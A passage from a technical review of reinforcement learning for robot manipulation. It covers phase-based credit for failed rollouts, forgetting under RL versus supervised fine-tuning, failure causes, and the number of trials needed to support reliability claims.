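The new method is meant to identify the point at which a rollout becomes unrecoverable. A success label can't do this, because a robot that never touches the connector and one that stops just short of the socket both score zero.

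Chen and colleagues divide each task into phases with fixed weights. For the connector, the phases are reaching (0.08), grasping (0.22), aligning (0.15) and inserting (0.55). They use the simulator's exact positions and forces to detect when each phase ends. A rollout's credit is the total weight of the phases it completed, plus part of the weight of the phase where it failed.

Suppose the robot aligns the connector and gets 40% of the way through the insertion phase. Its credit is 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67. The completed phases receive a reward of 0.67 and the insertion phase receives 0. The algorithm converts each reward r into a label, 2r − 1, which is +0.34 for the completed phases and −1 for the insertion. Training then makes actions with positive labels more likely and actions with negative labels less likely, while the policy continues to learn to imitate the real demonstrations.

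This protects good early actions only when the failure comes late. If the robot fails halfway through the grasp, its credit is 0.19, so even the successful reach gets a label of −0.62. The algorithm still discourages the reach, though less than the grasp.

To check whether the phases identify the right moment, the researchers took 192 failed rollouts, restored the simulator to several points in each rollout, and let the policy continue from each point 16 to 32 times. They defined the boundary as the moment when the policy's chance of success fell below 50%. The method identified the correct phase in 78% of rollouts, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common phase. Its estimate of the moment was typically off by 19 steps, or about two seconds.

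Early in training, most failures happened during the grasp. As the policy improved, they moved towards the last phase of each task. Before RL, failures on the physical robot under changed conditions included:

- grasps that missed because the new lighting threw off the robot's estimate of position;
- a broom that arrived beside the cube, or pushed it in the wrong direction;
- a connector that stopped over the socket, a few millimetres out of line.

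Near-misses in the last phase were the most common. After training, the boundary came 31 steps later on average. The chance of recovery rose by 21 percentage points near the boundary but by only 4 points well beyond it. RL therefore gave the robot more time to correct a mistake but did little for attempts that were already nearly lost. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the single camera couldn't show how far away the object was. More practice with the same camera may not fix these failures.

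### Whether new skills erase old ones

A robot that learns a second task may get worse at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers measure it as the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, after the policy learns later tasks.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO on one LIBERO task after another. The policy received only a success signal and never returned to earlier tasks. Success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 points in one group of tasks and 1.0 in another, but rose by 2.4 points in the group of long tasks. Success on tasks the policy never practised rose by 3 to 6 points. Elaborate methods for preventing forgetting gave no consistent benefit, and several slowed learning.

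The recipe relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the network's original weight matrices W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀. Hu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time to find out what prevented forgetting.

| Training | Success on practised tasks | Forgetting (points) | Success on unpractised tasks |
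|---|---|---|---|
| RL with LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| RL without LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0% |
| A much smaller network | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0% |

The difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning fits the reweighting formula. On-policy RL only shifts probability among actions the policy already takes, so the result tends to stay close to the initial policy. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a demonstrated action however unlikely it was before, which can require much larger changes to the policy.

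RL doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. In Korniak and colleagues' simulation study, a critic-based method made the robot much worse at picking up wine bottles, which it hadn't practised with. The method retrained the whole action expert and reused old data, so it lacked two of the protections in Hu and colleagues' recipe.

Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, a paper from the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, also report little forgetting, but with a very different kind of RL. Their robot never attempts a task during training. In each recorded situation, the policy proposes eight action chunks, and GRPO rewards those closest to what the demonstrator did:

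reward = 0.7 × (share of matching action tokens) + 0.3 × (closeness of the movement) + 0.1 × (valid format).

The policy learned six LIBERO tasks together and then four more in sequence, with ten demonstrations each. Training also replayed five demonstrations of every earlier task. The table compares this method with supervised fine-tuning of the same model. Average success is measured on the tasks learned so far, across the whole sequence.

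| Tasks | Forgetting, supervised | Forgetting, RL | Average success, supervised | Average success, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 6.8 | 1.5 | 79.7% | 94.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 14.0 | 3.7 | 71.7% | 91.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 25.2 | 3.1 | 54.4% | 90.3% |
| LIBERO-Long | 17.3 | 12.8 | 47.3% | 64.5% |
| Physical robot, four tasks | 18.3 | 6.1 | 44.2% | 75.9% |

The two papers seem to disagree about LoRA. Liu, Li and colleagues retrained the whole network and lost little, but Hu and colleagues lost 41 points when they did the same. The replayed demonstrations probably explain part of the difference, and the KL penalty in Liu, Li and colleagues' method may too. LoRA may be one of several ways to keep a policy close to its old behaviour.

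In both papers, RL led to much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But Hu and colleagues worked only in simulation, and the reward in the other paper measures similarity to demonstrations rather than success. Neither paper includes a test of a physical robot that learns one job after another from the outcomes of its own attempts, as a workplace robot would have to.

### Failures sorted by cause

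The phase in which a rollout fails doesn't always show the cause. A missed grasp may come from poor lighting, a slippery object or a misunderstood instruction. An engineer can tell these apart by repeating the failed attempt with one condition returned to its original setting. If the robot succeeds under the original lighting, for example, the problem was perception.

| Cause | Typical failure | Effect of RL so far |
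|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reaches beside an object after the camera moves | Small unless practice includes the change |
| Grounding of the instruction | Fetches the usual object instead of the named one | Small, and harmful with some rewards |
| Contact | Connector catches on the edge of the socket | Often large |
| Recovery | Carries on after missing the object | Large for mistakes caught early |
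| Running out of time | Still adjusting its grip at the time limit | Large when the reward favours speed |

RL helps most when the robot's own actions cause the failure, because practice then produces many examples of both the mistake and its correction. In Chen and colleagues' connector task, both PPO and the new method raised successes under changed conditions from 10 to 21 in 30 trials. Practice on a physical robot more than tripled success at driving a screw. The gain was much smaller for a peg task practised in a simple simulator, perhaps because the simulated contact was less accurate.

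The clearest result on recovery comes from the test by Liu, Gao and colleagues in which the object moved during the rollout, and the clearest on speed comes from the Ethernet task.

Perception errors are harder for RL to fix, because the policy has to practice under the change that causes them. Varying the camera in simulation provides that practice, but so do varied demonstrations, with much less computation.

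Ignored instructions are a problem of the same kind. If a scene with soup and butter always comes with the instruction to fetch the soup, a policy can ignore the instruction and still earn full reward, so more practice won't correct it. RL can teach the policy to follow the instruction only if the same scene comes with different instructions and the reward depends on which object the robot fetches. A learned reward that doesn't distinguish between the objects may make the problem worse, as the increase in wrong-object failures on the drawer task showed.

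### How many trials a reliability claim needs

The 96-robot fleet's policy packaged a phone correctly in 118 of 120 trials, or 98.3%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 94% to 99.5%, so a robot that packs 1,000 phones a day could package anywhere from about 5 to 60 of them incorrectly.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. If a policy fails with probability p, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this has to be at most 0.05 when p = 0.01, which gives

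n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) ≈ 299.

As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. EXPO-FT's 240 successes in 240 attempts, pooled across eight tasks, therefore rule out an average failure rate above about 1.2%. Any failure during the test makes it longer:

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
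| 2 | 628 |

Even a good policy will often fail the shortest test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Demonstrating the 99.9% success rate that Humanoid is aiming for would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 50 hours at one minute per trial.

Comparing two good policies is harder still. An engineer needs about 2,300 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 98% to 99%. Most of the physical-robot evaluations described so far used between 20 and 120 trials per task. That is enough to show that RL raised success from 40% to 70%, but not that a policy is ready to work unattended.

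These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the job. Three hundred successes in one kitchen are weak evidence that a robot will succeed in the next, which will have different lighting and a different table. The relevant sample size is then the number of kitchens. A robot that works well in ten out of ten kitchens could still fail in up to about a quarter of all kitchens.

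Occasional changes in conditions can cause a large share of a policy's failures. Suppose a policy succeeds 98% of the time in normal conditions and 56% of the time after someone knocks the camera, which is about OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with altered cameras. If the camera is out of place for 5% of attempts, overall success falls only to about 96%, but the failure rate doubles from 2% to about 4%.

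Each new version of a policy also needs its own test. Further training can make a policy worse, as it did with the smaller fleets, so 300 successes by last month's version don't show that this month's is reliable. A robot that keeps learning at work may change faster than anyone can test it. Engineers can reduce this risk by releasing updates less often, and by running the old version in a share of attempts for comparison, as Humanoid does.
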